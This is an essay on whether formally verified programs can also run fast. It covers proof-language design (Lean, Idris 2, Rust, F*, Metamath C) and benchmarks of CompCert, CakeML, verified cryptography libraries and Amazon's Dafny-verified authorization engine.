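*The Lean Language Reference*, published by Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, calls the literal chain representation "horrendously inefficient" and explains that Lean keeps it for proofs. Compiled programs on a 64-bit machine instead store any number below 2⁶³ directly in a machine word, with one bit set aside to mark the word as a number and not an address. A library for arbitrarily large integers handles anything bigger. Adding two numbers near one million then takes a few instructions, including checks of the marker bits and of whether the result still fits.

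This substitution enlarges the trusted base, because people prove things about chains and then run something else. Lean makes the same substitution inside its proof checker. Lean FRO acknowledges that if one of these shortcuts failed to match its definition, it could undermine soundness, meaning Lean might accept a proof of something false. The shortcut covers only the built-in numbers, so new ones that a programmer defines the same way still run as slow chains.

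One compromise is to define numbers as lists of binary digits, which adds nothing to the trusted base. One million has 20 binary digits, so an addition takes about 20 steps. This is no longer hopelessly slow, but it is still many times slower than addition in hardware.

### Copying, cleaning up and translating

Proofs are also easier when data never changes. Suppose someone has proved that the largest element of `xs` is 7. If the program can overwrite elements of `xs`, every later step of the proof has to establish that `xs` hasn't changed. Most proof languages avoid this by being purely functional. Instead of overwriting an element, a function returns a new array with the change, so any fact about the old array stays true.

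Implemented literally, this is also slow. An array of a million 8-byte entries takes up 8 megabytes, and a loop that updates each entry once would copy the whole array a million times, writing 8 terabytes in total, while a C program would write 8 megabytes. Functional programmers often store such data in a tree instead, where an update copies only the branch that leads to the changed entry, or about 20 nodes for a million entries.

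A program has to free the memory that old copies occupy. C programmers release memory by hand, so a proof about a C program must show that the program never uses memory it has already released. Many functional languages instead have a garbage collector, which finds and reclaims memory that the program can no longer reach. The collector removes a class of proof obligations, but it takes processor time, needs spare memory and can pause the program at an awkward moment.

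Finally, many proof languages don't produce machine code themselves. People who write programs in Rocq usually translate them into OCaml or Haskell and compile the result. Edwin Brady created Idris, a dependently typed language meant more for programming than for mathematics. In Serokell's interview *From Whitespace to Idris*, he says his code generators have always output C or Scheme, never assembly.

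Translating the program into another language saves a lot of work, but the program then inherits that language's memory management and its way of storing data. The translation also usually drops facts from the proof, such as that a number never exceeds 255, so the next compiler can't use them to store the number in a single byte.

### Erasure and the quantities in Idris 2

Some of the waste is material that only the proof needs, and erasure removes it. Rocq and Lean separate logical statements from ordinary data, and their rules prevent a program's result from depending on which proof of a statement it receives. Their compilers can therefore delete the proofs without changing what the program computes.

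Brady, who wrote his doctoral thesis on compiling dependent types, found that erasing only the types isn't enough. He told Serokell that this leaves behind a lot of data that isn't a type but that only the compiler uses.

With the type "list of length *n*", a cell that adds an element to the front of a list produces a list of length *n* + 1. In a literal implementation, the cell stores *n* along with the element and the address of the remaining list. A list of a million elements then stores a million lengths that the program may never use. Because these lengths are ordinary numbers, a rule that deletes only proofs does not remove them.

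In Idris 2, every variable has a quantity, which is 0, 1 or unrestricted. A variable with quantity 0 is available only during type checking. The compiler leaves it out of the compiled code and rejects any program that would need it at run time. For example, the function that joins two lists takes lists of length *n* and *m* and returns a list of length *n* + *m*. These lengths are part of the function's type, and both have quantity 0. The function only has to go through the first list, so it doesn't need the numbers. If someone edited it to print *n*, the compiler would reject it until they changed the quantity of *n*, and the program would then have to keep *n* available at run time.

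A program must use a variable with quantity 1 exactly once. This suits an open file, which a program should close once and not use again. It can also make in-place updates safe. If updating an array uses up the program's only access to the old version, no later code can read the old contents, so the update can overwrite them.

Brady described this part of the language as still experimental, though people were using it. He also called Idris a research project and said he wouldn't expect anyone to use it in production. He said it would be a nightmare for an academic if everybody used the language, because a few colleagues would have to support it. He hopes mainstream languages will adopt the ideas.

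### Overwriting data that has one owner

Lean supports in-place updates without requiring the programmer to specify quantities. Every object in memory carries a reference count, the number of references to it. The program raises the count when it stores another reference and lowers it when it drops one. When the count reaches zero, the program immediately frees the object's memory, so there is no separate garbage collector.

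The count also tells the program when it may overwrite. Before it updates an array it checks the count. If the count is one, no other part of the program can observe the old version, and the update happens in place. Otherwise the program makes a copy and updates that. Docs.rs' *high_level.rs*, a Rust rendering of part of Lean's runtime system, has this whole decision in one short expression:

```
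if lean_is_exclusive(a) { a } else { lean_copy_array(a) }
```

In proofs, a Lean array is just a wrapper around a list. Lean FRO says that when a program runs, arrays perform comparably to mutable arrays in ordinary languages, as long as there is never more than one reference to the array.

That condition is easy to break by accident. If each round of a loop leaves behind an extra reference to the current array, each round copies the whole array, and the loop over a million entries is back to copying 8 terabytes. The results are the same and the proofs still hold, so neither a proof nor a functional test would reveal the problem, and Lean's type checker doesn't report it. Updating the reference counts also takes time. Even the fast array read in *high_level.rs* raises the count of the element it returns, though a separate "borrowed" version skips this.

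### Ownership and separation logic

If a compiler can work out in advance which part of a program owns each value, the program doesn't need to count references. In Rust, every value has one owner. At any moment, other code may borrow the value through either any number of read-only references or a single reference that can change it. The compiler enforces these rules and inserts the instructions that free the memory when the owner goes out of scope, so most Rust programs need neither a garbage collector nor reference counts.

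Verus, a verifier for Rust, relies on Rust's rule that no other code can read a value while one piece of code has write access to it. Verus can therefore treat the assignment `v[i] = x` as if it created a new list. The proof looks like one about a functional program, even though the processor only overwrites one word of memory.

Not all code fits Rust's rules, and C has no such rules. Suppose a program has two pointers, *p* and *q*, and writes 7 to the memory at *p*. If the memory at *q* held 5 before the write, it still holds 5 only if the two addresses are different. With 100 pointers, 4,950 pairs might share an address, and an ordinary proof would have to show that none of them do.

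Separation logic has a special "and" for this, written ∗. The statement *p* ↦ 3 ∗ *q* ↦ 5 means that memory splits into two parts that don't overlap, with 3 stored at *p* in one and 5 stored at *q* in the other, so *p* and *q* must be different addresses. By the logic's main rule, called the frame rule, code that takes memory from state P to state Q also takes P ∗ R to Q ∗ R, where R describes any memory the code doesn't use. Once we have proved that writing 7 to *p* changes *p* ↦ 3 into *p* ↦ 7, it follows that the same write changes *p* ↦ 3 ∗ *q* ↦ 5 into *p* ↦ 7 ∗ *q* ↦ 5. The rule covers the other 98 pointers in the same way, with no extra proof work.

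Iris is a Rocq framework for separation logic that also handles multithreaded programs. The RustBelt project used it to prove that a core version of Rust's type system prevents memory errors. Rust's `unsafe` keyword marks code in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks. RustBelt also proved that other code can use several libraries containing `unsafe` code without breaking the type system's guarantees.

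Ownership alone doesn't make a program correct. In *Secure version of C++?* (Kottalam, Carlson and Dougherty, 2024), an exchange on a guaranteed-safe AI mailing list, Jey Kottalam points out that Rust has escape hatches such as `unsafe` and does not prove logical correctness. A Rust version of `Largest` that returned the smallest element would still compile. In the same exchange, Kris Carlson mentions meeting someone who was building a "crash-free" low-level language to replace C in AGI. This is close to the argument for a new language, but freedom from crashes is a far weaker property than correctness, because a program can give wrong answers for years without crashing.

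### Restricted subsets and checked compilation

F* is a dependently typed language that also uses an SMT solver. Programmers can use the whole language for specifications and proofs, but the code that will run has to stay within a subset called Low*. The subset has fixed-width integers, arrays and explicit control over memory, and it excludes features that would need a garbage collector. A tool erases the proofs and turns the remaining code into C that looks much like handwritten code. The drawback is that programmers have to prove things that rarely concern a functional programmer, such as that two arrays don't overlap.

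The C code still has to go through a compiler. One can use a verified compiler, such as CompCert for C or CakeML for a dialect of the functional language ML. The alternative is translation validation, in which a separate tool checks the compiler's output for each program, without a general proof about the compiler.

Suppose a compiler replaces *x* × 8 with an instruction that shifts the binary digits of *x* three places to the left. The validator turns this into the claim that both give the same result for every 64-bit *x*, and an SMT solver searches for a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, this piece of the translation is right, even if the compiler has bugs elsewhere. If the compiler had shifted by two places, the solver would find that *x* = 1 gives 4 instead of 8. For a loop, the validator has to pair points in the source with points in the machine code. It then proves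 that if the two programs agree at one pair of points, they also agree at the next, much like proving a loop invariant.

This lets developers use a mature compiler with all its optimisations, which probably matters more for speed than anything else in the language. But the validator has to run every time somebody compiles the program, and it may fail to validate a correct translation because it can't handle an unusual optimisation. The developers must then turn that optimisation off or improve the validator.

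### A proof that removes a run-time check

Most of these techniques keep a proof from slowing a program down, but a proof can also make a program faster. The simplest case is reading from an array.

If a C program reads element 8 of a four-element array, it gets whatever lies in memory past the array's end, which causes many security holes. Most safer languages prevent this by comparing the index with the array's size before every read. In Lean, `xs[i]!` makes this comparison at run time and reports an error if it fails. `xs[i]` makes no comparison, but the compiler accepts it only with a proof that `i` is smaller than the size, as Lean FRO's *Init.GetElem* explains. Lean FRO's textbook *Functional Programming in Lean* illustrates this with an array of four tree names. Reading element 2 gives "elm" (counting starts at 0), while a program that reads element 8 doesn't compile.

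The code in *high_level.rs* shows what the proof saves. A checked read does the following:

1. Test whether the index is a small number stored directly in its word.
2. Remove the marker bit.
3. Compare the index with the array's size.
4. Read the element.

With a proof, the program needs only steps 2 and 4. If `Largest` reads a million elements, this removes two million tests, which would take about 0.7 milliseconds at one cycle each on a 3 GHz processor. The actual saving may be smaller, because processors are good at predicting a test that always has the same result. In some languages it may be larger, because it is harder for a compiler to make a loop handle several elements at once if the loop might stop with an error at any element. Lean also has a version whose index is a plain machine word, which makes step 2 unnecessary too. Lean FRO says this version is as fast as an array read in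 C.

The proof that an array read is in bounds can be very short. In a Lean forum thread, *Array bounds in for loops* (Dupuis and Miller, 2023), Frédéric Dupuis asked about a loop whose index `i` ran from zero up to the size of the array. Lean had rejected the loop because it couldn't find a proof that `i` was in range. Kyle Miller replied that one can give the name `h` to the fact that `i` lies in the loop's range and pass the relevant half of that fact to the array read. This takes a few extra characters, and erasure removes the proof from the compiled program. Miller added that he felt the loop should work without the extra characters.

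Ordinary compilers can often remove the bounds check from a loop as simple as this one. A proof is more useful when the safety of an access depends on code outside the loop. Suppose every entry of an array `next` should be a valid index into another array, `data`, and a loop reads `data[next[i]]`. Nothing in the loop shows that the read from `data` is safe. If a programmer proves that every function that writes to `next` keeps its entries in range, the compiler can omit the check from all such reads.

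### Languages designed for both goals

Magmide is the most direct attempt to build a language that is both verifiable and fast. Its author, the GitHub user blainehansen, describes it as a proof language for "working software engineers" who want provably correct code that runs directly on the hardware. In the README, blainehansen argues that the software that most needs to be correct often also most needs to be fast.

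The design has two languages. Logic, a dependently typed language much like Rocq's, exists only at compile time. Host is an ordinary imperative language that runs on the machine. People use Logic to define what Host programs mean and to prove things about them, and Host runs the proof checker for Logic. The plan is to use Rust as Host, define the meaning of Rust inside Logic, and then speed up the proof checker with verified Rust code.

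A programmer may skip a proof, but doing so uses up a "correctness token" and marks the code and everything that calls it as unproven. The author complains that Iris users verify hand-made transcriptions of their code, and wants to prove things about the code that runs.

According to the README, none of the technical ideas are new, and Magmide would only combine them. It says such a language doesn't exist yet because academics get little credit for combining existing ideas and companies can't easily make money from a programming language. It says Rust exists because Mozilla paid for years of research, though Mozilla may never have earned the money back.

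This explanation is plausible, but Magmide provides little evidence that only the incentives are missing. In May 2024 its README still described the project as very early, with "basically everything" left to do. The repository consisted mostly of notes and exploratory proofs, and the author was experimenting with models of very simple assembly languages. Defining the full meaning of Rust would be a large project even for a well-funded team.

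Metamath C had a narrower goal and got further. It is part of Mario Carneiro's doctoral dissertation, *Metamath Zero*, which is about how to trust a proof checker. Carneiro wanted a checker small enough for a person to read and understand, and a proof that the bytes of its executable are correct. He judged Rocq, Lean and Isabelle unsuitable as a starting point because their logical cores are so complex that verifying a checker for them would be nearly impossible.

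Programs in Metamath C look somewhat like C or Rust, with added specifications and "ghost" variables that exist only for the proof. The compiler produces an executable file and a proof about the file's bytes, stated in terms of a formal description of the Intel processor. This is stricter than translation validation as described above, because a very simple program checks the proof, and nobody has to trust the compiler or an SMT solver. If the compiler makes a mistake, it fails to produce a valid proof.

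Carneiro also cared about checking speed. The fastest checker for Metamath, the older system he built on, took under a second on his machine to check a library of more than 30,000 mathematical proofs. However, he listed the theorems about the assembler and the compiler as work in progress, and described the fully verified checker as an eventual goal.

Programmers using evm.asm don't need a compiler. They write instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design, directly in Lean and prove there what the instructions do. The project concerns the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), which runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Some systems produce cryptographic proofs that such a program ran correctly, but these proofs cover only the instructions that ran. If a faulty compiler produced the wrong instructions, the cryptographic proof would still be valid.

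One of the operations computes the bitwise AND of two 256-bit numbers, in which a bit is 1 only if it is 1 in both inputs. RISC-V registers hold 64 bits, so each number occupies four words in memory. The code loads a word from each number, combines them and stores the result, repeats this for the other three pairs of words, and then adjusts one address, for a total of 17 instructions, or 68 bytes. In the specification, the ∗ of separation logic means that the words lie in separate places in memory. Lean's checker confirms that the code leaves the correct 256-bit result in memory. The code is hand-written assembly, so it should run as fast as any other assembly with the same instructions.

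By April 2026 the developers had proved 24 operations in this way, but they tell readers not to use the project for anything of value. The proofs rely on a description of RISC-V that is "vibe-generated", meaning that an AI system wrote it and people largely took it on trust. Nobody has compared the description with the official specification or tested it against a real processor, so even valid proofs may not hold for actual RISC-V hardware.

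Checking the proofs is a separate problem. Lean FRO (2026) reports that turning code and specifications into proof obligations inside a proof assistant has not scaled so far. Chlipala's group documented the problem in Rocq, and it has reappeared in Lean, including in connection with Kraken, a Lean model of Intel-compatible processors started after a hackathon in December 2025. Andres Erbsen, an experienced Rocq user at Google, has reduced the problem to a challenge about a toy language with a handful of commands.

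### Whether two linked languages count as one

Lean is already a single language for both programs and proofs, and people write large programs in it. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) lists Lean's own compiler, parser and build system among the software written in Lean. De Moura is Lean's chief architect and has an interest in presenting it well, but a language whose own compiler is written in it is at least fast enough for some serious work.

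Other developers connect two existing languages. The company Cryspen makes hax, a tool for proving properties of ordinary Rust code in Lean. Two tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate the Rust code into Lean functions, while the usual Rust compiler produces the program that runs. Cryspen's *This Month in Hax* (2026) describes two kinds of automatic proof that users can choose between. One reasons with symbols, while the other breaks numbers into individual bits and uses a solver to complete the proof. The second kind suits code like Cryspen's example, the encryption algorithm ChaCha20.

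This satisfies the weaker version of premise 3, that the proof has to be *about* the program. Someone who wants one language could fairly object that the translation may go wrong, leaving Lean functions that don't match the Rust code. Cryspen pins the exact versions of the translation tools and of the Lean library that models Rust's core functions, and warns that other combinations are untested.

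But the problem of translation remains even with a single language. When Lean compiles a function, it replaces chains of successors with machine words and lists with arrays.

| Design | What the proof is about | What runs | What people trust in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean alone | Lean functions | Machine code, by way of C | Lean's compiler and runtime system, the C compiler |
| Rust with hax | A Lean translation of the Rust code | The Rust compiler's output | Charon, Aeneas, the model of Rust's core library, the Rust compiler |
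| Metamath C, when complete | The bytes of the executable | The same bytes | The model of the Intel processor |
| evm.asm | RISC-V instructions | The same instructions | The model of RISC-V and the encoding of the instructions |

All four designs also depend on the specification and the proof checker being correct. Metamath C, which would leave the least to trust, involves one language for programs, another for writing proofs and a third for checking them. The number of languages therefore seems to matter less than how many unproven steps lie between the proof and the machine, and whether programmers will tolerate the tools. Magmide's split into Logic and Host suggests that even a design intended as a single product may end up containing two languages.

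### When the programmer is an AI

Most of these remedies make programming harder. Low* requires proofs about memory, Rust rejects programs that its compiler can't show to be safe, and evm.asm requires people to write assembly. Language designers normally treat this as a serious drawback because few people will accept it.

In *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?*, published on ploeh blog in March 2026, the programmer Mark Seemann considers the suggestion that AI systems might as well write machine code, since programming languages exist for people to read. He answers that C code can run on many kinds of processor, and that a strict type system rules out whole categories of errors whether or not anyone reads the code. He wouldn't trust an AI-written C system connected to the internet, even if it had passed its tests. He therefore argues that a language for AI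 authors should have as many built-in safeguards as possible, perhaps including dependent types, even if people would find them inconvenient. He credits the developer Szymon Teżewski with the principle that if AI systems write all the code, designers should optimise for verifiability rather than ease of writing.

Seemann says he doesn't know much about formal methods, and he writes about ordinary software without discussing running speed. His argument still bears on premise 5, because people often dismiss languages that offer both proof and speed as too tedious to use. If an AI system does the tedious part, something like Low* or assembly inside Lean may be good enough, and nobody has to invent a language that is also pleasant for people.

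One difficulty is that AI systems learn to program from existing code, and far more of it is in Python than in Idris. Seemann himself thinks JavaScript or Python will probably win. Another is that people still have to read the specifications, so at least that part of the language has to suit human readers.

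## Measurements: how fast verified software runs

Developers have timed enough verified software to test premise 5, that no existing language offers both proof and speed. But how fast a verified program looks depends on what it is compared with. It may be faster than ordinary code and still slower than code that specialists have tuned for one processor. And when a company replaces an old program with a verified one, it usually changes the design too, so some of any speedup may come from the new design.

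### CompCert against GCC

CompCert, the verified C compiler, allows an unusually clean comparison because anyone can compile the same C program with CompCert and with GCC, a widely used free compiler, and time both results. The C program itself needs no proof, because CompCert's theorem covers only the translation to assembly. Users can choose how much GCC optimizes a program for speed. Level -O0 does almost no optimization, while -O2 is a common choice for finished software.

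*A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) compares CompCert with GCC 4.0.1 on a PowerPC processor. CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as GCC's at -O0. On average, it was 7 per cent slower than GCC's at -O1 and 12 per cent slower than at -O2. The test suite was too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggested that CompCert's code was fast enough for critical embedded software, though not for high-performance computing.

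The gap looks wider today. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, compare CompCert 3.17 with GCC 15.2.0 on an AMD Ryzen 9 5900X, a desktop processor. On 29 small programs, GCC's code at -O2 takes 0.796 times as long as CompCert's, so CompCert's code takes about 26 per cent longer. For a developer who spends a billion dollars on computing, that would mean about $260 million of extra hardware. (Most of an AI developer's computing runs on graphics processors, for which CompCert doesn't generate code at all.)

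Wang and colleagues also timed six larger programs from SPEC CPU2026, an industry benchmark suite. CompCert's code took longer than GCC's by these amounts:

- SQLite, a database: 1 per cent
- Zstd, a compression program: 39 per cent
- NAB, which models molecules: 52 per cent
- LBM, which simulates fluids: 54 per cent
- TeaLeaf, which simulates heat conduction: 59 per cent
- Neutron, which simulates the movement of particles: 119 per cent

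These figures come from single runs, some of them on different days, so the 1 per cent difference for SQLite could be noise, but a factor of two is too large to be. The programs are all those in the suite that are written entirely in C and use only the part of it that CompCert supports, so nobody chose them to favour either compiler.

The simulations probably lose the most speed because they spend their time in loops over large arrays, where an aggressively optimizing compiler can rearrange the loop or handle several elements with one instruction. A database spends much of its time following addresses and waiting for memory, which compilers can do little to reduce.

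CompCert produces slower code because it has fewer optimisations, since somebody has to prove each one correct. The proof itself doesn't slow the compiled program. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the French company Framatome uses CompCert for software that controls nuclear power plants and shuts down reactors. Engineers draw a diagram of the control functions, a generator turns it into C, and CompCert compiles the C for an Arm processor.

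The generated C does a lot of copying because it stores each signal in its own small structure. CompCert treats each copy as a single built-in operation that none of its optimisations can change. At the end of compilation, unverified code expands the operation into processor instructions.

To address this, Berard and Kreckel merge copies of neighbouring memory and then use wider instructions. In their example, two word-sized loads and one single-byte load cover two neighbouring structures. An untrusted program proposes which copies to merge, and a verified checker accepts or rejects the proposal. They also replace the unverified expansion code with a verified version, so the faster compiler has a smaller trusted base than the old one.

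For some users, CompCert is already the fast option. According to *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021), developers of safety-critical software such as avionics often switch off almost all compiler optimisation because this makes the software easier to get approved. Their realistic alternative to CompCert is something like -O0, and in 2009 CompCert's compiled code ran twice as fast as -O0 code. The 2021 paper acknowledges that CompCert's moderate optimisation discourages developers of less critical embedded software from using it.

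On the Kalray KV3, a processor with many simple cores, a version of CompCert with extra verified optimisations produced faster code than GCC 7.5.0 at optimisation level -O1 on 20 of 21 benchmarks, but slower code than GCC at -O2 on 17 of them.

Further optimisation can also narrow the remaining gap. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active time to improve the code produced by a Lean version of CompCert, provided the correctness theorem still held. The model added loop unrolling, instruction scheduling and one other optimisation, with a proof for each. On the 29 small programs, the compiled code then ran in 11.7 per cent less time than with the original CompCert, closing more than half of the gap to GCC. The model had tuned its changes on those same programs, so the gain on others may be smaller.

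### CakeML against other ML compilers

CakeML compiles a functional language, so its programs have many of the sources of overhead described in the previous section, such as unbounded integers and garbage collection. In *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, Tan and colleagues timed 16 programs on a 2.7 GHz Intel i7 laptop. They compared CakeML with MLton, Poly/ML, SML/NJ and Moscow ML, mostly in versions from 2017.

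On small programs that never overwrite data, CakeML came fairly close to the other compilers in speed. With MLton and Poly/ML configured to use unbounded integers, as CakeML does, CakeML was the fastest of the three on two programs that compute Fibonacci numbers. The numbers in these programs fit into a machine word, so CakeML did not need the slower arithmetic it uses for larger numbers.

One of the other programs computes digits of π and does need very large numbers. MLton ran it much faster than CakeML because MLton passes the arithmetic to GMP, a highly tuned library. CakeML was also slower on programs that overwrite arrays, partly because it could not remove bounds checks, the comparisons that Lean can skip when given a proof.

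With 1,000 megabytes of memory, none of the programs spent a significant share of its time in the verified garbage collector. With 10 megabytes, three ran out of memory. CakeML's correctness theorem explicitly permits this, because the definition of the source language has no limit on memory.

CakeML's developers also prove the compiler's own machine code correct by running the compiler on its source code inside the proof assistant HOL4. One step takes about 9 hours and the next takes 24 to 30. The wait doesn't affect users, but a developer who changes one optimisation needs more than a day to rebuild the verified compiler.

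### Lean against OCaml

*CompCert4Lean* also allows a comparison between Rocq and Lean as languages for writing verified programs. The original CompCert is written in Rocq, then translated into OCaml and compiled. The port is written in Lean, which compiles it by way of C. Both versions use largely the same algorithms, so the time each takes to compile the same C program is a rough measure of how fast programs written in each language run.

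The Lean version took about 2.2 times as long on the 29 small programs and 1.5 to 2 times as long on the six larger ones. These figures come from single runs. Both times include the same preprocessing and assembly, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. But the Lean version also spends extra time converting data back and forth, because it still uses CompCert's OCaml code to read C and print assembly.

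The first Lean version was much slower. It took so long to compile some programs that the developers could not complete their tests. One cause was the reference-count problem described in the previous section. A function updated an array of neighbours in a graph and then read from the old version, so Lean had to copy the whole array before updating it. Moving all the reads before the first update made the copy unnecessary.

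For other slow functions, the developers wrote a faster replacement and proved it equal to the original. Lean substitutes the fast version when it compiles the program, while existing proofs still refer to the slow one. Unlike Lean's built-in shortcut for natural numbers, this adds nothing to the trusted base, which already included the Lean compiler.

A slowdown of about a factor of two is far smaller than the factor of three million for adding numbers represented as chains. But a single program that AI agents ported in six weeks is weak evidence of how fast Lean programs can run, and it doesn't show anything about Idris 2. In a fair test, experts would write the same programs in Lean or Idris 2 and in C or Rust, and tune each version with equal effort.

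### Cryptography

Cryptographic routines suit verification better than almost any other software. A routine that multiplies two 256-bit numbers is short, and its specification is a line of arithmetic. Good implementations also run in "constant time", meaning their running time doesn't depend on the secret key, so that an attacker can't learn about the key by timing them. Constant-time code has to avoid many of the branches that make other programs hard to analyse.

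Cryptography is also a demanding test of speed, because a verified library has to compete with some of the most carefully optimised code in use. Servers run cryptographic routines billions of times a day, and specialists have spent years hand-tuning the assembly in libraries such as OpenSSL.

*EverCrypt* (Protzenko, Parno and colleagues, 2019) presents a library written and verified in F*. The library combines two earlier projects. HACL* supplies portable C code generated from Low*, a restricted subset of F*, and Vale supplies assembly for particular processors, also verified in F*. When a program calls an algorithm, EverCrypt selects the implementation that suits the machine.

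In Microsoft's *EverCrypt cryptographic provider offers developers greater security assurances*, the developers claim that EverCrypt performs as well as popular existing libraries. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, which takes a different approach with Amazon's cryptographic library, grants that EverCrypt can match hand-tuned OpenSSL but objects that it had not seen wide mainstream adoption as of 2021. By 2025, however, both Firefox and the Linux kernel used EverCrypt code, according to *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues.

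Chlipala's generated code for a prime of the user's choice comes from the Fiat Cryptography project. Knowing the prime in advance allows shortcuts. For example, the widely used Curve25519 is named after the prime *p* = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. To find the remainder of a large number after division by *p*, a program can split the number into *a* × 2²⁵⁵ + *b*. Since 2²⁵⁵ and 19 leave the same remainder, the program can replace the number with 19*a* + *b*, which is much smaller, and so avoid division. A generator that has this rule and its proof can apply it to other primes of a similar form. Chakarov and colleagues count Fiat Cryptography among the verified projects that industry has adopted to some extent.

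Amazon's library *s2n-bignum* contains arithmetic routines written directly in assembly rather than produced by a generator. Its developers tune the routines by hand and with an automatic optimiser, and prove in the proof assistant HOL Light that each one computes the right result. In *The s2n-bignum library of formally verified ECC software*, Harrison (2024) describes their performance as competitive and notes that they are part of AWS-LC, Amazon Web Services' cryptographic library.

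AWS (2024) published figures from before and after the change, measured with AWS-LC's own benchmarking tool on Amazon's Graviton2 processor. With *s2n-bignum*, RSA signatures per second rose from 299 to 496 for 2,048-bit keys and from 42 to 78 for 4,096-bit keys. The central operation of Curve25519 nearly doubled, from 6,497 to 12,868 per second. The smallest of the seven improvements was 33 per cent.

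The baseline here is Amazon's own earlier code, which may not have been the fastest available for that processor. But the developers of rival libraries evidently take *s2n-bignum* seriously. lib25519 (2024), a library that specialises in Curve25519, gives its own cycle counts beside those of OpenSSL and *s2n-bignum*.

The results are similar for ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand attacks by quantum computers, which the United States adopted as a standard in 2024. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* reports that a verified implementation is 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as previous ones on Graviton processors and 1.5 to 2 times as fast on x86. The implementation's Arm assembly comes from SLOTHY, a program that searches for an arrangement of instructions to keep a particular processor as busy as possible. This assembly is very hard to review by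 hand, so a proof is especially useful. According to ICMC's *Fast, Formal, FIPS* (2026), the verified ML-KEM code is now in AWS-LC, which handles billions of cryptographic operations a day.

The gains are small or absent where the old code was already well tuned. Amazon's developers also wrote and verified a new Arm version of AES-XTS, an encryption method. Amazon's *Formally verified AES-XTS* reports that, for a typical input of 512 bytes, the new version ran about as fast as the original or slightly faster.

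At the extreme, verification leaves existing code unchanged, so the code runs exactly as fast as before. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* describes proofs about two routines already in Amazon's library, AES-256-GCM and SHA-384. The code is a mix of C and x86 assembly derived from OpenSSL.

### Operating systems and servers

Larger systems are harder to compare, because two operating systems or databases seldom do exactly the same job. How much verification slows them down depends first on which code runs. Developers who verify a program written in an ordinary language can keep using that language's compiler. For example, the SCION internet router runs Go code, which its developers verified with a tool for Go, and the operating-system kernel seL4 is a C program with proofs in Isabelle.

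Verus works the same way for Rust, so a Verus program should run exactly as fast as the same program without its annotations. But a developer who cared only about speed might have written a faster program. For example, a single lock on a whole table is much easier to reason about than a separate lock on each entry, but it lets only one thread use the table at a time. Developers may settle for the slower design because they can prove it correct.

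IronFleet, a 2015 project, instead used Dafny to write and verify complete distributed services. Its developers proved that the services never do anything wrong and that they eventually respond. Dafny's compiler produces the program that runs, so the program's speed depends heavily on that compiler.

### Amazon's authorization engine

Whenever somebody uses a service on AWS, a program called an authorization engine decides whether to allow the request. It checks the request against policies that customers write, such as "Eve may read and write the jpg files in her folder". More than 200 services together call the engine over a billion times a second. Chakarov and colleagues describe how Amazon replaced the old engine, a Java program, with one verified in Dafny.

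The new engine went into use in early 2024 and makes decisions three times as fast as the old one. Average latency (the time a request waits for an answer) fell by 65 per cent across all services. On four services with heavy traffic, average latency fell by 69 per cent, and the 99.9th-percentile latency, which only one request in a thousand exceeds, fell by 85 per cent. The new engine finished 95 per cent of requests there sooner than the old engine finished its median request. Amazon doesn't disclose absolute times.

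These measurements come from real traffic, and few programs run at a larger scale. But the baseline is ordinary production code that had been in use for about a decade, and the paper doesn't compare the new engine with an unverified rewrite. A good team that spent four years on a new, unverified Java engine might also have made it much faster than the old one.

The function that matches wildcards shows how the proof helped. Policies can contain the wildcard `*`, which stands for any text, including none. The specification defines matching in a few lines. When the pattern begins with `*`, it tries both letting the `*` stand for nothing more and letting it absorb the next character of the text. This definition is easy to read but can be very slow to run. Suppose the pattern is `*a` repeated ten times and then `b`, and the text is thirty `a`s. The match fails, but only after the program has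 tried all of the about 30 million ways to choose ten of the thirty letters.

The developers therefore wrote a second version with an ordinary loop, whose running time grows at worst with the square of the input's length. This example takes at most on the order of a thousand steps. They proved that the second version gives the same answer as the specification for every pattern and text. It is 220 lines of Dafny, including 111 that are used only for the proof and that the compiler removes.

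The developers made later improvements the same way. When they found a slow case in live traffic, they optimised it, proved that the answers were unchanged and deployed the new version. For example, they removed repeated computations and stopped copying data that nothing would modify. They never observed an optimisation causing a wrong answer.

Getting fast Java out of Dafny took more work. To test whether a pattern was empty, the code produced by Dafny's standard compiler converted the pattern's length to an arbitrary-precision integer and then checked that integer's sign. It also used immutable collections instead of Java's own. Amazon's team wrote a new compiler for a restricted part of Dafny that corresponds closely to Java. This part uses ordinary Java integers and Java lists, and the team specified in Dafny what each library method for lists does.

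This compiler has no correctness proof, and neither do the descriptions of the Java library. The team tested both extensively and ran the new engine beside the old one on live requests. This revealed seven mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. *Baking for Dafny* (2025) presents a way to compile Dafny through CakeML, which would remove an unverified compiler from the trusted base. CakeML might be a poor choice for this engine, though, because it was weakest on programs that overwrite data.

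Slow proof checking also caused problems. At one point, most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, even when the two were unrelated, and this delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The team ran the checks in parallel on many machines, which cut the wait from 30 minutes to under 10, and rewrote the most fragile proofs to spell out more of the steps. In one module, this increased the proof code from 300 lines to 1,100. A smaller company might have given up, although none of these problems or fixes affected how fast the engine ran.

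### Where the speed comes from

| System | Language of the proof | What runs | Speed against the baseline | What the developers proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert 3.17 | Rocq | Machine code from C | 26% more time than GCC 15.2.0 at -O2 on small programs; 1% to 119% more on larger ones | The assembly behaves as the C program should |
| CakeML | HOL4 | Machine code from ML | Close to other ML compilers on small pure programs, behind on imperative ones | The machine code behaves as the ML program should, unless memory runs out |
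| CompCert4Lean | Lean | Lean, by way of C | 1.5 to 2.2 times the compile time of the Rocq and OCaml version | The same as for CompCert |
| EverCrypt | F* | C and assembly | About equal to hand-tuned OpenSSL | The routines meet their specifications |
| *s2n-bignum*, RSA and Curve25519 | HOL Light | Hand-written assembly | 1.3 to 2 times the operations per second of Amazon's earlier code | The routines compute the right results |
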